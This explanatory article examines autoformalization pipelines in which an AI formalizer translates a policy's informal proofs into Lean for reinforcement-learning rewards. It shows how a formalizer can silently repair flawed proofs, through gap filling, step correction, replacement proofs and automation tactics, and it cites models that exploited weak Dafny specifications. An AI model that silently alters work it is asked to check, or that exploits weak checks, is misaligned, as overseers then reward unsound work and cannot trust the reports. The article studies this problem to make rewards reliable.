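# Autoformalizers that silently repair flawed informal proofs during reward computation

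## How a Lean check becomes a reward for an informal proof

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. Much current work uses Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by its rules. The translator, called an autoformalizer or formalizer, is usually a language model.

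A formalizer can also help train another model, called the policy. The policy writes an informal proof, in the mixture of prose and symbols that mathematicians use, and the formalizer translates it into Lean. If Lean accepts the translation, the policy receives a reward, and training makes proofs of that kind more likely. The method is attractive because nobody has to read the proof.

The weak point of this process is the translation into Lean. The formalizer may fix errors in a proof while translating it, so that Lean accepts an argument the policy never made. A silent repair is any unreported change by the formalizer that lets an invalid informal proof pass the check. The policy then receives a false-positive reward, which is a reward for an invalid proof.

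### Lean, tactics and "sorry"

A Lean file states a theorem in an exact syntax and then proves it. Kim and Yun (2026) describe this process in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. The statement begins as a goal, which a sequence of commands called tactics reduces to simpler goals. One tactic might simplify an expression, and another might split the problem into cases. When no goals remain, a core component of Lean called the kernel checks that the result is a valid proof of the original statement.

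Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. It lets an author check that a statement is well formed before anyone has proved it. Here is a small theorem in that condition:

```
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  sorry
```

These lines mean that if n is an odd integer, then 8 divides n² − 1. Writing them from the English sentence is statement translation. Replacing `sorry` with a formal version of somebody's written argument is proof translation, a separate task that has had less attention.

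Statement translation came first. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) found that language models could perfectly translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems into Isabelle, another proof assistant. *Mathesis* (2025) trains a statement translator by reinforcement learning, with feedback on whether its Lean is well formed and whether it preserves the meaning of the original. For proofs, a common approach is to translate only the statement and have a search program find any sequence of tactics that proves it. *ProofBridge* (2025) instead translates the theorem and proof together, then runs a repair loop. It notes that Lean's checker "cannot ensure semantic equivalence" between the formal proof and the informal one.

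### A reward of one or zero

In reinforcement learning the policy produces many attempts, a scoring rule gives each a number, and training shifts the policy towards the attempts that scored well. Proof assistants suit this because their verdict is automatic. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) states the usual rule for a theorem x and a candidate proof y:

R(x, y) = 1 if y proves x, and 0 otherwise.

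Several of the systems described below train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of answers to one problem, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the policy writes eight proofs and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing proof gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing proof about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the passing text and lowers that of the failing text, regardless of why a proof passed.

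With an informal proof, the whole pipeline runs as follows.

1. The policy receives a theorem in ordinary language. A Lean version of the statement may already exist, or the formalizer may have to write one.
2. The policy writes an informal proof.
3. The formalizer reads the theorem and the informal proof and writes a Lean proof.
4. Lean checks that proof. If it reports an error, many systems hand the error message back to the formalizer for another attempt. This is a compiler feedback loop, and it ends when Lean accepts the file or the attempts run out.
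5. The policy receives 1 for an accepted file and 0 otherwise.

The object that Lean checks in step 4 is the formalizer's text. The object that the reward reinforces in step 5 is the policy's.

A policy that writes its own Lean avoids this split. Kim and Yun train such policies, so the text that Lean checks is the same text that is rewarded. They can also use the position of an error. If the third tactic of a proof fails, they treat it and every later tactic as wrong and adjust the reward there. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style problems, this raised one model's success rate from 56.7% to 59.2% at 64 attempts per problem. In the informal pipeline, the same error message would point to a line of the formalizer's Lean, which might not correspond to any sentence in the policy's proof.

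Models can still exploit a reward when no translator is involved. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The share of the verified reward that the models earned rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of them had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solution. The fault was in the statements to be proved, and the verifier still judged the models' own work.

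Researchers still work with informal proofs because much of the reasoning happens in prose. In *HERMES*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that formal proving loses the exploratory freedom of informal problem solving.

### What a pass certifies

When Lean accepts a file without `sorry`, the formal statement has a proof. If that statement means the same thing as the original theorem, the theorem is true.

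That second condition can fail on its own. *Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 1 − 2 + 3, which equals 3 in Isabelle if the translator declares the numbers as natural numbers, because subtraction there stops at zero. The paper also reports translated statements with contradictory hypotheses, such as x > 0 and x < 0, from which anything follows. In such cases, the proof that passes the check proves a different theorem. Silent repair is a separate problem that can occur even when the statement is translated perfectly.

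Silent repair can occur because a pass doesn't indicate which proof established the theorem. Lean's kernel enforces proof irrelevance, meaning that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal by definition. The kernel checks each step of the formal proof it receives, but it has no access to the informal proof and cannot check whether the two are similar.

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares three Lean proofs with Euclid's proof in the *Elements* that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid argues by contradiction. He supposes one side is longer, cuts off a piece equal to the shorter side, and derives an absurdity. The first Lean proof lays a mirrored copy of the triangle on the original and finishes by symmetry, using none of Euclid's steps. The second, from earlier work, keeps his outline but leaves many of his sentences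 to an automatic tactic. The third, the paper's own, follows him sentence by sentence. Lean accepts all three as proofs of the same statement. The paper is about translation quality and involved no reward, but a reward that depends only on Lean's verdict would be identical for all three.

This indifference is harmless for a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem holds, but it is more awkward for training. The reward was supposed to measure whether the policy's argument is sound, and a pass does not establish that. If the training problems are theorems already known to be true, a pass adds no information about the statement either.

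### Three ways to repair a proof

The theorem about odd squares shows how this works in practice. Suppose the policy writes:

> Let n = 2k + 1. Then n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1). This is divisible by 4 and by 2, so it is divisible by 8.

The algebra is correct, but the last inference is invalid. The number 4 is divisible by both 4 and 2, but not by 8. Divisibility by two numbers guarantees divisibility by their product only when the two numbers have no common factor greater than 1. The theorem is still true because k and k + 1 are consecutive, so their product is even, and 4 times an even number is a multiple of 8.

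A faithful formalization keeps the claims, reasons and errors of the informal proof as written. Here it would have to derive "8 divides m" from "4 divides m" and "2 divides m" alone. No such derivation exists, so Lean would reject the attempt and the policy would correctly receive no reward. If Lean accepts the file, the formalizer must have departed from the informal argument. Small variants of the flawed proof show the main ways this can happen.

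*Gap filling* supplies a substantive argument that the informal proof lacks. Suppose the policy stops at 4k(k + 1) and declares it "clearly divisible by 8". The formalizer might write:

```
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := h
  have expand : (2*k + 1)^2 - 1 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) := by ring
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := Int.even_mul_succ_self k
  exact ⟨m, by rw [expand, hm]; ring⟩
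```

The first two lines of the proof follow the policy: they set n = 2k + 1 and do the algebra. The next line fetches from Lean's library the fact that k(k + 1) is even. That fact is the whole difficulty of the theorem, and the policy never mentioned it. (Every formal proof has to add some detail, so where translation ends and repair begins is open to dispute.)

*Step correction* replaces a wrong step with a right one. Suppose the policy expands (2k + 1)² − 1 as 4k² + 2k. At k = 1 this gives 6 instead of 8, so Lean would reject the equation. But if the formalizer writes 4k² + 4k instead, the equation passes and the rest of the proof can be made to follow. The passing result does not show that the formalizer changed a coefficient.

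A *replacement proof* ignores the given argument and proves the theorem another way. An odd number n leaves remainder 1, 3, 5 or 7 on division by 8. The squares of these remainders are 1, 9, 25 and 49, which all leave remainder 1, so 8 divides n² − 1. The formalizer can have Lean check these four cases without introducing k. Lean would accept this proof regardless of the informal argument it was paired with, even an empty one.

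### Systems that score informal reasoning through formalization

Published systems differ in how much of this pipeline they contain. None of those described here appears to translate whole informal proofs, revise the translations using Lean's errors, and use the result as a reward during reinforcement learning. The teams that reward or filter informal solutions also don't seem to have counted silent repairs. They report solve rates, benchmark scores or agreement with human labels, which are not enough to work out how often repairs occur.

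Early work by Zhou and colleagues used Isabelle as a filter, without any training. A language model wrote 64 informal solutions to each problem. For each solution, models made ten attempts at a formal statement and a formal sketch of the argument, and an automated prover filled in the low-level steps. A solution survived if any of its ten attempts passed, and the most common answer among the survivors became the final answer. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, simple majority voting solved 67.2% and the filtered vote solved 71.4%. The filtered result rose to 79.4% when a stronger model, GPT-3.5, wrote the formal statements.

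Zhou and colleagues knew that models could turn incorrect statements into correct ones, sometimes by changing a formula, and they built filters against it. The filters checked only the statements, not the arguments. When they removed the informal solution from the translation and had the prover work from the statement alone, the share of problems solved fell only from 31.9% to 29.2% in number theory, from 61.8% to 60.7% in algebra and from 61.0% to 60.3% in prealgebra. So on problems of this difficulty, most of the benefit came from checking the answer. One exception was a problem about least common multiples that the prover could not solve alone. It succeeded when given the translated steps of a good solution, but failed with solutions that merely stated the answer.

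*Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the full pipeline. Two models answered each question, and GPT-4o translated their reasoning into Lean, with up to five rounds of revision based on compiler feedback. These revisions raised the share of translations that Lean could run from 60% to 87%. If both answers passed the Lean check, they became examples for a new model to imitate. If one passed and one failed, the pair trained the model to prefer the one that passed. Lean's verdicts therefore served as a training signal, but through a fixed dataset rather than a live reward.

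Leang and colleagues also checked the verdicts against human judgement in 54 cases where the Lean code had run. The pipeline had verified 37 of these solutions, including 5 of the 19 that people judged flawed. A language model acting as judge without Lean passed 12 flawed solutions, so formalization did help. But the analysis does not separate the causes of the five errors. GPT-4o may have repaired the reasoning, mistranslated the question, or formalized only part of the argument. Leang and colleagues also inspected ten translations that had needed revision, and found mostly wrong tactics, wrong theorem names and bad syntax. They were looking for errors in the Lean code, so it remains unclear whether the revised versions still matched the solutions.

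*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean's verdict as a live reward. The policy writes a group of solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. The system formalizes the problem together with that answer and looks for a proof. If Lean accepts one, every solution with that answer earns 1. If not, a fallback rule lowers the reward of the majority and spreads a small signal over the other answers. The formalizer never receives the reasoning in the solutions, so it cannot repair it. But a solution that reaches the right answer by a bad argument still earns the full reward, as it would if the formalizer had replaced that argument with a valid proof.

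Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, tried to measure how often right answers rest on bad steps. They formalized individual reasoning steps and found that formal checks refuted 39.3% of the steps in solutions with correct final answers, against 52.4% in solutions with wrong ones. Some of these refutations may come from errors in translation rather than in the original steps. In their own training method, the policy writes the formal checks itself, between sentences of its reasoning, and the main reward depends on the final answer. Their preparation of training data also involved repair, but in the opposite direction, with a model rewriting the prose to match the check's result when that result differed slightly from the one expected.

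Other systems translate one step at a time. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) turns each step of a solution into a Lean statement ending in `sorry` and passes it to a separate prover. Each step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. A small neural network converts the sequence of states into a score for choosing among finished solutions. Ospanov and colleagues run similar checks while the model is still reasoning. The formal statement must compile, and a model must judge that its translation back into English is equivalent to the original step. A prover then tries to prove both the statement and its negation. In both systems the prover writes its own proof, so a step with a true conclusion can pass even if the solution gave a bad reason for it. Both teams use the results to improve an existing model's answers, not to train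 it.

Tests on proofs known to be wrong are rarer, though *LeanTutor* (2026), a tutoring system, includes them. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *LeanPRM* to prevent repair. They wanted to label each step of an informal proof as correct or incorrect, to create training data for a model that checks proofs. One model writes each informal step together with its Lean counterpart in a single pass, without seeing Lean's output. If it saw the output, they explain, it "would repair its mistakes or give up", and the errors they wanted to label would be lost. After Lean has run, a second model checks that the prose and the formal proof state the same mathematics.

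Another language model, auditing the labels blind, disputed only 1 of 52 proofs that the method had labelled correct. It found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect, largely because the Lean had failed for formal reasons although the mathematics was sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then discarded the classes of failure that the audit showed to be mostly formal. Passes were therefore much more trustworthy than failures here, where the writer of the Lean had no error messages to work from. A compiler feedback loop removes many of those needless failures, but it also gives the formalizer the information that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues deliberately withheld.

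## When an addition by the formalizer counts as a repair

Even a faithful formalizer has to add some detail that the informal proof leaves out. Mao and colleagues require it to fill the obvious gaps without changing the structure of the argument. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) gives an example in its discussion of "logical leaps". If a + √b = 2 + √22 for natural numbers a and b, a reader sees at once that a = 2 and b = 22, but in Lean the step takes a proof by contradiction and a check of the possible values.

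Few people would hold that addition against the proof's author. In the proof about odd squares, by contrast, a single added line supplied the essential reasoning. The length of an addition in Lean is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes the verdict on the informal proof. Philosophers of mathematics have long debated the closely related question of how an informal proof can be good enough when the ideal is a formal one.

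### Rigor as routine translation

The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane described an ordinary proof as a sketch with "sufficient detail to make possible a routine translation" into a formal proof. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls this the standard view of rigor and gives it a precise form, in which "routine" means algorithmic. In his 1934 dissertation, Mac Lane had described about twenty types of step that recur in proofs, such as substituting a definition, each with a fixed procedure for expanding it into elementary logic.

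Hamami's version of the translation has three stages. One example is the classical proof that √2 is irrational, which moves from "a² is even" to "a is even" without comment.

1. The reader breaks up every inference that is not immediately clear. A student might add here that if a were odd, a² would be odd too.
2. Each inference is now an instance of a rule that the reader has learned, and each rule has a derivation behind it. Substituting these derivations repeatedly leaves only axioms and basic rules of logic.
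3. A further algorithm rewrites the result in a formal system.

The last two stages are substitution, but the first is a search for a proof, since checking that C follows from P is the same task as proving "if P, then C". Without a limit on this search, a "proof" that merely restated a theorem would count as rigorous whenever somebody could prove the theorem. Hamami therefore requires that the search method be common background knowledge in the field and that it be able to fill the gap in a reasonable time. A proof that relies on an unproved lemma fails if a typical mathematician would need days to prove the lemma.

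Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, considers the standard view essentially correct but asks how anyone could meet its demands. If a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each step of a formal derivation, the chance of judging 100 steps correctly is about 37%, and for 400 steps it is below 2%. Part of Avigad's answer is that informal proofs are more robust than formal ones. A reader can credit a paper with proving a theorem while noting that one of its lemmas is misstated but easily fixed. Since mathematicians already accept some proofs that need corrections, it is hard to treat every change by a formalizer as proof that the original was invalid.

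### Objections to the standard view

Many of the objections concern the word "routine". John Robinson argued that formalizing a proof often takes considerable ingenuity and feels like a fresh mathematical problem. Hamami replies that a procedure can be algorithmic and still be very hard to carry out. This reply may save the standard view, but it also means that being algorithmic isn't enough to distinguish translation from repair. A program that searches through all possible formal proofs is also an algorithm, and it will eventually prove any provable theorem, whatever the informal argument was. The distinction therefore has to depend on the limits on knowledge and time.

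Brendan Larvor objected that a fully formalized argument is no longer the same reasoning. Hamami answers that the standard view never required the translation to preserve the reasoning, and likens translation to compiling a program into machine code. This is a reasonable defence of a theory of rigor, but a reward for the policy's own reasoning needs a translation that preserves that reasoning. Larvor later argued in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* (2022) that translating an informal proof is a creative act. Weatherall and Wolfson note in *Epistemic Value of Proof* (2024) that writers on the standard view still differ on this point.

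Fenner Tanswell pointed out that one informal proof can correspond to several formal proofs, and asked what stops it from corresponding to both a correct and an incorrect one. Hamami answers that the relevant formal proofs are those that routine translation produces, and that translating a proof correctly judged rigorous will produce a correct one. This answer covers only sound informal proofs. A flawed proof can have one translation that fails at the flaw and another that avoids it, and the formalizer chooses between them.

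*Rigor and formalization* (2024) rejects Hamami's reconstruction more broadly. It argues that the reconstruction depends on controversial claims about knowledge and the mind, and no longer serves the view's original purpose of making sense of rigor in mathematical practice. Hamami concedes that the account of how mathematicians judge proofs is an empirical claim that needs more evidence.

### A test for additions

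The standard view of rigor can still provide a working test, even if it fails as a complete theory. An addition is *elaboration* if the intended reader could quickly supply it from shared background knowledge, and a repair if it needs a new idea. Elaboration doesn't change the verdict on the proof because the author was entitled to omit it.

The addition must also support the step in the way the informal proof does. *ProofFlow* (2025) describes a proof in which step L3 follows from step L2. One version of its pipeline proved L2 but then derived L3 from an earlier step, L1. Such a shortcut might use only routine mathematics, but it would have hidden the error if the inference from L2 to L3 had been invalid. *ProofFlow* considers this a critical failure when the goal is translation, though not a problem when the goal is any correct proof of the theorem.

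What counts as routine depends on the reader. In *Rigour and Proof*, Tatton-Brown (2023) approaches validity through how people learn to read and write proofs, and *Rigor in Context* suggests that evaluating rigor may be largely social. On either account, a step that needs no comment in a research seminar could need a full paragraph in a first-year course.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that a proof for one such audience can omit. The system translates university students' linear algebra proofs into Lean and returns feedback, so it produces verdicts rather than rewards. Its prover uses a small library of lemmas. Rubric lemmas correspond to items in the marking scheme, while side-support lemmas cover smaller facts that students are not expected to write out. The researchers tested the library on full-credit answers from past exams and added side-support lemmas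 where the prover failed, so earlier human marking helped decide what students could omit.

LeanSide warns the student about a large jump if the prover needs more than one rubric lemma for a single step. If the assembled proof needs more than two, LeanSide treats the student's proof as incomplete even though Lean has accepted the formal version. It can also mark a mathematically valid step as incorrect because the step's level of detail does not fit the rubric.

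The strength of the formalizer also matters. Hamami recounts that the philosopher Mark Steiner faced a version of this problem in 1975. Steiner proposed that a mathematician knows a proof if the mathematician could produce a formal version of it with the help of a logician who supplies no premises. A dull logician might fail through no fault of the mathematician, but a "superhuman" logician would find a complete proof even if the mathematician were ignorant. Steiner's solution was to specify a logician who is brilliant at symbolic manipulation but lacks mathematical creativity. A formalizer that can prove the training theorems unaided is superhuman in this sense.

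The benchmark *ProofGap* (2026) gives a prover the facts available at one point in a solution and a claim to derive from them. It withholds the informal step from the prover and accepts any derivation that passes the checker. If a pipeline defined "routine" as whatever its prover could fill in this way, each upgrade of the prover could change which additions count as repairs.

LeanSide's lemma count could have the same problem. Its prover needs the library because it is a fast model with fairly weak reasoning. A stronger model could prove a rubric fact from scratch without using any rubric lemma, so the count would miss it.

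In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) delete a stated reason from a proof. Any tactic that rederives the claim then counts against the formalizer, even a single short one, so they don't have to judge difficulty. This works for their translation test because they know what the original proof said, but a reward pipeline has no earlier version of the policy's proof to compare against.

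### Genuine gaps, acceptable elisions and local repairs

A grader also needs a way to sort the faults it finds. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, provide one for a system that produces verdicts without using Lean. It rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks of ordinary language, and a language model checks each block. When the model finds fault with a block, it must choose one of three labels:

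- A **genuine gap** is a missing justification that would take a substantive new argument to supply.
- An **acceptable elision** is a missing justification for a correct step that is obvious to an expert or needs no explicit argument.
- A **local repair** applies when the justification is wrong, but the step is correct or needs only a little work, such as fixing a sign or citing the right lemma.

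Another language model call then turns the reported faults into a final verdict, using a strictness threshold that the user describes in words. For example, someone checking a paper before publication might want to know about typos that another user would ignore.

A formalizer in a Lean pipeline is elaborating when it fills in an acceptable elision and gap filling when it closes a genuine gap. Graders are most likely to disagree about local repairs, because something in the informal proof really was wrong. None of the definitions covers a false step that cannot be fixed with a little work, though a grader would presumably call it a genuine gap.

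### Hard cases

The following examples all concern true theorems, so a capable formalizer could get each of them past Lean.

Suppose the proof about odd squares contains the equation 4k² + 4k = 4k(k − 1), followed by a line stating that k and k + 1 are consecutive. That line shows that the minus sign is a typo, so changing it to a plus sign is a typo correction. If the line had used k − 1 instead, the proof would have relied on the false equation, and the same change would be a step correction.

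A true claim can also come with a wrong reason. Suppose the proof says that k(k + 1) is even "because the product of two integers is always even". The formalizer might write:

```
have h : Even (k * (k + 1)) := Int.even_mul_succ_self k
```

This line states the claim without the reason. Adding the correct reason is a small enough fix to count as a local repair under Barkallah and colleagues' label, which depends on the amount of work. But the test for elaboration depends on what the addition contributes, and this one fails because it supplies the one idea the theorem needs, that one of two consecutive integers is even.

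Suppose an otherwise correct proof includes the remark that k(k + 1) is always divisible by 4. This is false when k = 1, but nothing later in the proof depends on it. Lean rejects the file if the formalizer includes the remark and accepts the file if the formalizer omits it. The argument for the theorem is equally good in both cases, so the reward depends on how the formalizer treats irrelevant sentences.

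The phrase "without loss of generality" often stands for a symmetry argument. Burgess and De Toffoli, in *What is Mathematical Rigor?*, explain that a proof for the case a > b may also work for b > a if the letters are switched. For example, a proof that a² + b² ≥ ab for nonnegative a and b can assume that b ≥ a. Then b² ≥ ab, and adding a² ≥ 0 gives the claim. Switching the letters leaves the claim unchanged, so proving the symmetry in Lean counts as elaboration rather than repair.

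Now take a² + 2b² ≥ 2ab, with the same assumption and almost the same proof: 2b² ≥ 2ab and a² ≥ 0. Switching the letters produces a different inequality, so the case a > b remains unproved. The theorem is still true because a² + 2b² − 2ab = (a − b)² + b². A formalizer that finds this identity has supplied the missing half of the proof. An expert could do so in one line, so a lenient grader might call it a local repair.

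Proofs often cite a theorem without checking all its hypotheses. For example, a proof might say that if n is odd and not a multiple of 3, then n² − 1 is divisible by 8 and by 3, and therefore by 24. Lean requires a proof of the last step's hypothesis, that 8 and 3 have no common factor greater than 1, and supplying it is elaboration. In the earlier argument from 4 and 2, the corresponding hypothesis is false, so elaboration cannot supply it. Hypotheses that are true but difficult to verify are harder to classify. For instance, when a proof exchanges a limit and an integral, checking the conditions may be most of the work.

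Whether a proof can call 4k(k + 1) "clearly divisible by 8" without justification depends most heavily on the reader. A number theorist would accept the omission, but in a first course on proofs, the missing fact that k(k + 1) is even may be what the exercise is meant to test. Even if that fact were a rubric lemma, omitting it would not make the proof fail LeanSide's thresholds, because a proof that needs only one rubric lemma passes.

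It is also unclear whether the policy already had the missing reason. Hamami imagines a game in which a challenger asks a mathematician to justify any step, and the mathematician may answer using only what they knew before declaring the proof rigorous. A trainer could question the policy in the same way, but the policy might work out the reason only when asked, which the game forbids.

### Counting false-positive rewards

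The table shows how these cases would be graded under three possible rules. The first column uses the rule from a prompt for Barkallah and colleagues' baseline grader, which counts a step as incorrect if it contains an error or builds on one. The middle column uses the standard of an exam marker who forgives slips but requires every key idea to be written down with a correct reason. The last column uses the standard of an expert who rejects only genuine gaps and accepts anything that a line of work would fix.

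| Flaw in the informal proof | Any error fails | A missing key idea fails | Only a genuine gap fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo that the next line corrects | False positive | Valid | Valid |
| True claim with a wrong reason | False positive | False positive | Valid |
| False remark that nothing uses | False positive | Valid | Valid |
| "Without loss of generality" without symmetry | False positive | False positive | Valid |
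| Unchecked fact that 8 and 3 share no factor | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| "Clearly divisible by 8" | Valid | False positive | Valid |

If Lean accepts a formal version of all six proofs, the number of false-positive rewards is four, three or zero, depending on the rule. Two studies of the same formalizer could therefore report very different repair rates even if they agree about what it did. The rules also can't be ranked from strict to lenient. "Clearly divisible by 8" passes under the rule against any error because it contains no false statement, but fails under the exam marker's rule.

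The designers of a reward pipeline need to decide what counts as a repair before training starts. They have to choose the intended reader and list the facts that a proof may use without justification. They should compare the formalizer's additions with that list, not with what the current prover can do. They also have to decide which earlier claims each step may use, and whether the policy should lose its reward for typos and for errors that the rest of the proof doesn't use. Human graders can then try the standard on sample proofs before they see Lean's verdicts, and revise it wherever they disagree.

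## Why formalizers repair the proofs they translate

Developers rarely ask a formalizer to correct the proofs it receives. Repairs happen anyway because of how these models learn Lean, how they respond to its errors, how much a single tactic can prove, and how much the text around a mistake reveals about the intended step. The design documents cited here mostly describe translating correct proofs, so they are better evidence of why repairs occur than of how often they do.

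### Training on proofs that work

Many proof translators began as theorem provers. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) trains its prover with the usual all-or-nothing reward, except that a failed proof earns a penalty instead of 0. The reward doesn't measure whether a proof follows an informal argument, because the prover's task doesn't include one. If a step fails, the model earns more reward by finding another way to complete the proof.

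Gui and colleagues tested four such provers as translators by giving them new prompts, since few models exist for translating proofs. They point out that proving a theorem and translating a given proof are distinct objectives. The difference is easy to miss on sound proofs, where a good prover and a good translator both produce files that Lean accepts. On a flawed proof, only the prover should produce a file that Lean accepts.

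*ProofBridge* fine-tunes a prover to translate informal proofs into formal ones. The prover, Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B, is a small model already trained with rewards for Lean proofs that compile. The fine-tuning data consists of 38,951 pairs of informal and formal proofs.

They built these pairs backwards, starting with the Lean proofs. People had written about 30% of them, and a Kimina prover had written the rest. About 6% failed Lean's check, so Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, revised those using the error messages. Gemini then wrote an informal version of each Lean proof, using a short solution sketch for 66% of the problems.

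Each informal proof in this training set therefore describes a formal proof that already works. The set has no wrong informal steps paired with Lean that keeps the error, so its examples don't distinguish faithful translation from writing Lean that compiles. If Gemini made a mistake in an informal version, the Lean would still be correct, and training on that pair would directly teach the formalizer to repair errors.

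Adding errors to the data does not necessarily help. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, note that existing Lean datasets consist almost entirely of correct proofs. They damaged 39,492 working proofs, for example by swapping one theorem or tactic for a similar one. This produced about 260,000 broken proofs, each paired with Lean's error message and the working original.

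Fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on these examples raised the share of broken proofs it could fix in one attempt from 1.1% to 27.4%, counting any proof that compiled as fixed. The experiment measured debugging rather than translation, because the model had no informal proof to follow. But a formalizer trained this way would have learned to replace faulty steps with working ones. Training it to translate faithfully would require examples in which the correct output preserves the fault.

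In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) report a pattern that fits this explanation. They gave formalizers single reasoning steps, some of which they had made invalid, and tested whether a prover could prove the resulting Lean statements. Models fine-tuned for formalization turned invalid steps into provable statements more often than general-purpose models did. Among the fine-tuned models, those that handled valid steps best were also the most likely to do this.

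In one of the steps, which assumed that 3ˣ = 5, Cornish and colleagues changed a correct value of 45 to 51. The Kimina formalizer then declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion follows from that assumption, including the wrong one. With the original 45, the same formalizer had correctly declared x to be a real number. But the fine-tuned and general-purpose models differ in more than their training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training. The comparison also covered only translated statements, not whole proofs or rewards.

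### The compiler feedback loop

After training, ProofBridge translates a proof as follows.

1. A search program finds five Lean proofs that resemble the input. With these as examples, the formalizer writes a Lean theorem and its proof.
2. Lean checks the file. If it rejects the file, the system extracts the error message and its location.
3. A language model judges whether the Lean theorem accurately represents the original theorem.
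4. If either check fails, the formalizer tries again. The loop ends when both checks succeed or after five repair attempts.

Neither check compares the Lean proof with the informal proof, since even the language model in step 3 looks only at the theorem statements. A replacement proof can therefore pass as easily as a faithful formalization.

ProofBridge's "semantic correctness" score has the same limit. It counts an output if Lean can verify that the output's theorem is equivalent to a reference theorem. With 32 tries per problem on miniF2F, the repair loop raised this score from 55.33% to 62.70%, and the share of problems with an accepted proof from 89.75% to 95.49%. These figures measure translation from standard reference proofs, so they don't show what the loop does to a flawed proof.

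The earlier example of step correction, in which the policy expands (2k + 1)² − 1 as 4k² + 2k, shows what could happen. Suppose the formalizer at first copies the mistake:

```
have expand : (2*k + 1)^2 - 1 = 4*k^2 + 2*k := by ring
```

The tactic `ring` proves algebraic identities by putting both sides into a standard form. Here the two forms differ, and Lean's error message displays the remaining goal, which amounts to 4k² + 4k = 4k² + 2k and so contains the correct coefficient. The formalizer could try other tactics, but none can prove a false equation. It could also drop the equation and prove the theorem another way. Changing a single 2 to a 4 is the smallest edit that works, while keeping the policy's equation would use up the remaining attempts and end in failure. Guo and colleagues observed corrections of this kind in their tutoring system.

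Developers have good reason to keep the loop because many Lean errors have nothing to do with the mathematics. *ProofFlow* includes a baseline in which a language model translates an entire proof at once. Only 1.1% of its translations compiled on the first attempt, but 14.1% compiled within five attempts when the model could use Lean's error messages. The most common problems were unknown theorem names and failed tactics. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that revising a proof with compiler feedback is 32 to 128 times more efficient than sampling independent attempts. Lean's messages do not separate these technical failures from mistakes in the informal proof, so a loop that fixes the technical failures will also fix the mistakes.

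Hiding the error messages would remove the hints, but repeated attempts would still favour repair. Suppose a formalizer has a 5% chance of repairing a flawed proof in each translation. If the pipeline makes 32 independent translations and accepts any that pass, the chance of at least one repair is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

### Tactics that absorb several steps

Some Lean tactics do a lot of reasoning in one command. For example, `linarith` searches the linear equations and inequalities available at that point for a combination that proves the goal. The formalizer doesn't have to write down the combination or any intermediate results.

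ProofFlow gives an example in which a single `linarith` merges three steps of an informal proof: lemmas L2 and L4, and the final conclusion that follows from them. The Lean proof has no separate line for either lemma, so if L2 had been false in the informal proof, the same Lean proof would have contained no false claim for Lean to reject.

A smaller case shows this in full. Gui and colleagues consider a proof that goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and then to x = 7. They change the 14 to 16, which makes the argument invalid. This Lean proof would pass alongside either version:

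```
example (x : ℝ) (h : 2*x + 3 = 17) : x = 7 := by linarith
```

The formalizer doesn't need to correct the wrong equation, because `linarith` completes the proof without it. Although `linarith` is only one word, it is a replacement proof.

ProofBridge includes a longer example about a point with negative coordinates, 6 units from the x-axis and 15 units from (8, 3). The informal proof derives x² − 16x − 80 = 0, factors it as (x − 20)(x + 4) = 0, and rejects x = 20 because x is negative. Kimina-Prover's translation goes directly from (x − 8)² = 144 to x = −4 with `nlinarith`, a relative of `linarith` that can also multiply facts. The translation never factors the quadratic or mentions 20, so an error in the informal proof's factoring would not have affected it.

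ProofBridge's score did mark this translation as wrong, but only because its theorem handled the variables differently from the reference. ProofBridge restricts the tactics used to compare theorems, on the grounds that allowing arbitrarily complex equivalence proofs would be too permissive. It does not restrict the tactics in the translated proof, where powerful automation can hide differences in the same way.

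Lean's `have` command, which introduces an intermediate claim, also allows shortcuts. ProofFlow points out that the proof of each new claim can use everything established before it, not just the facts that the informal proof uses.

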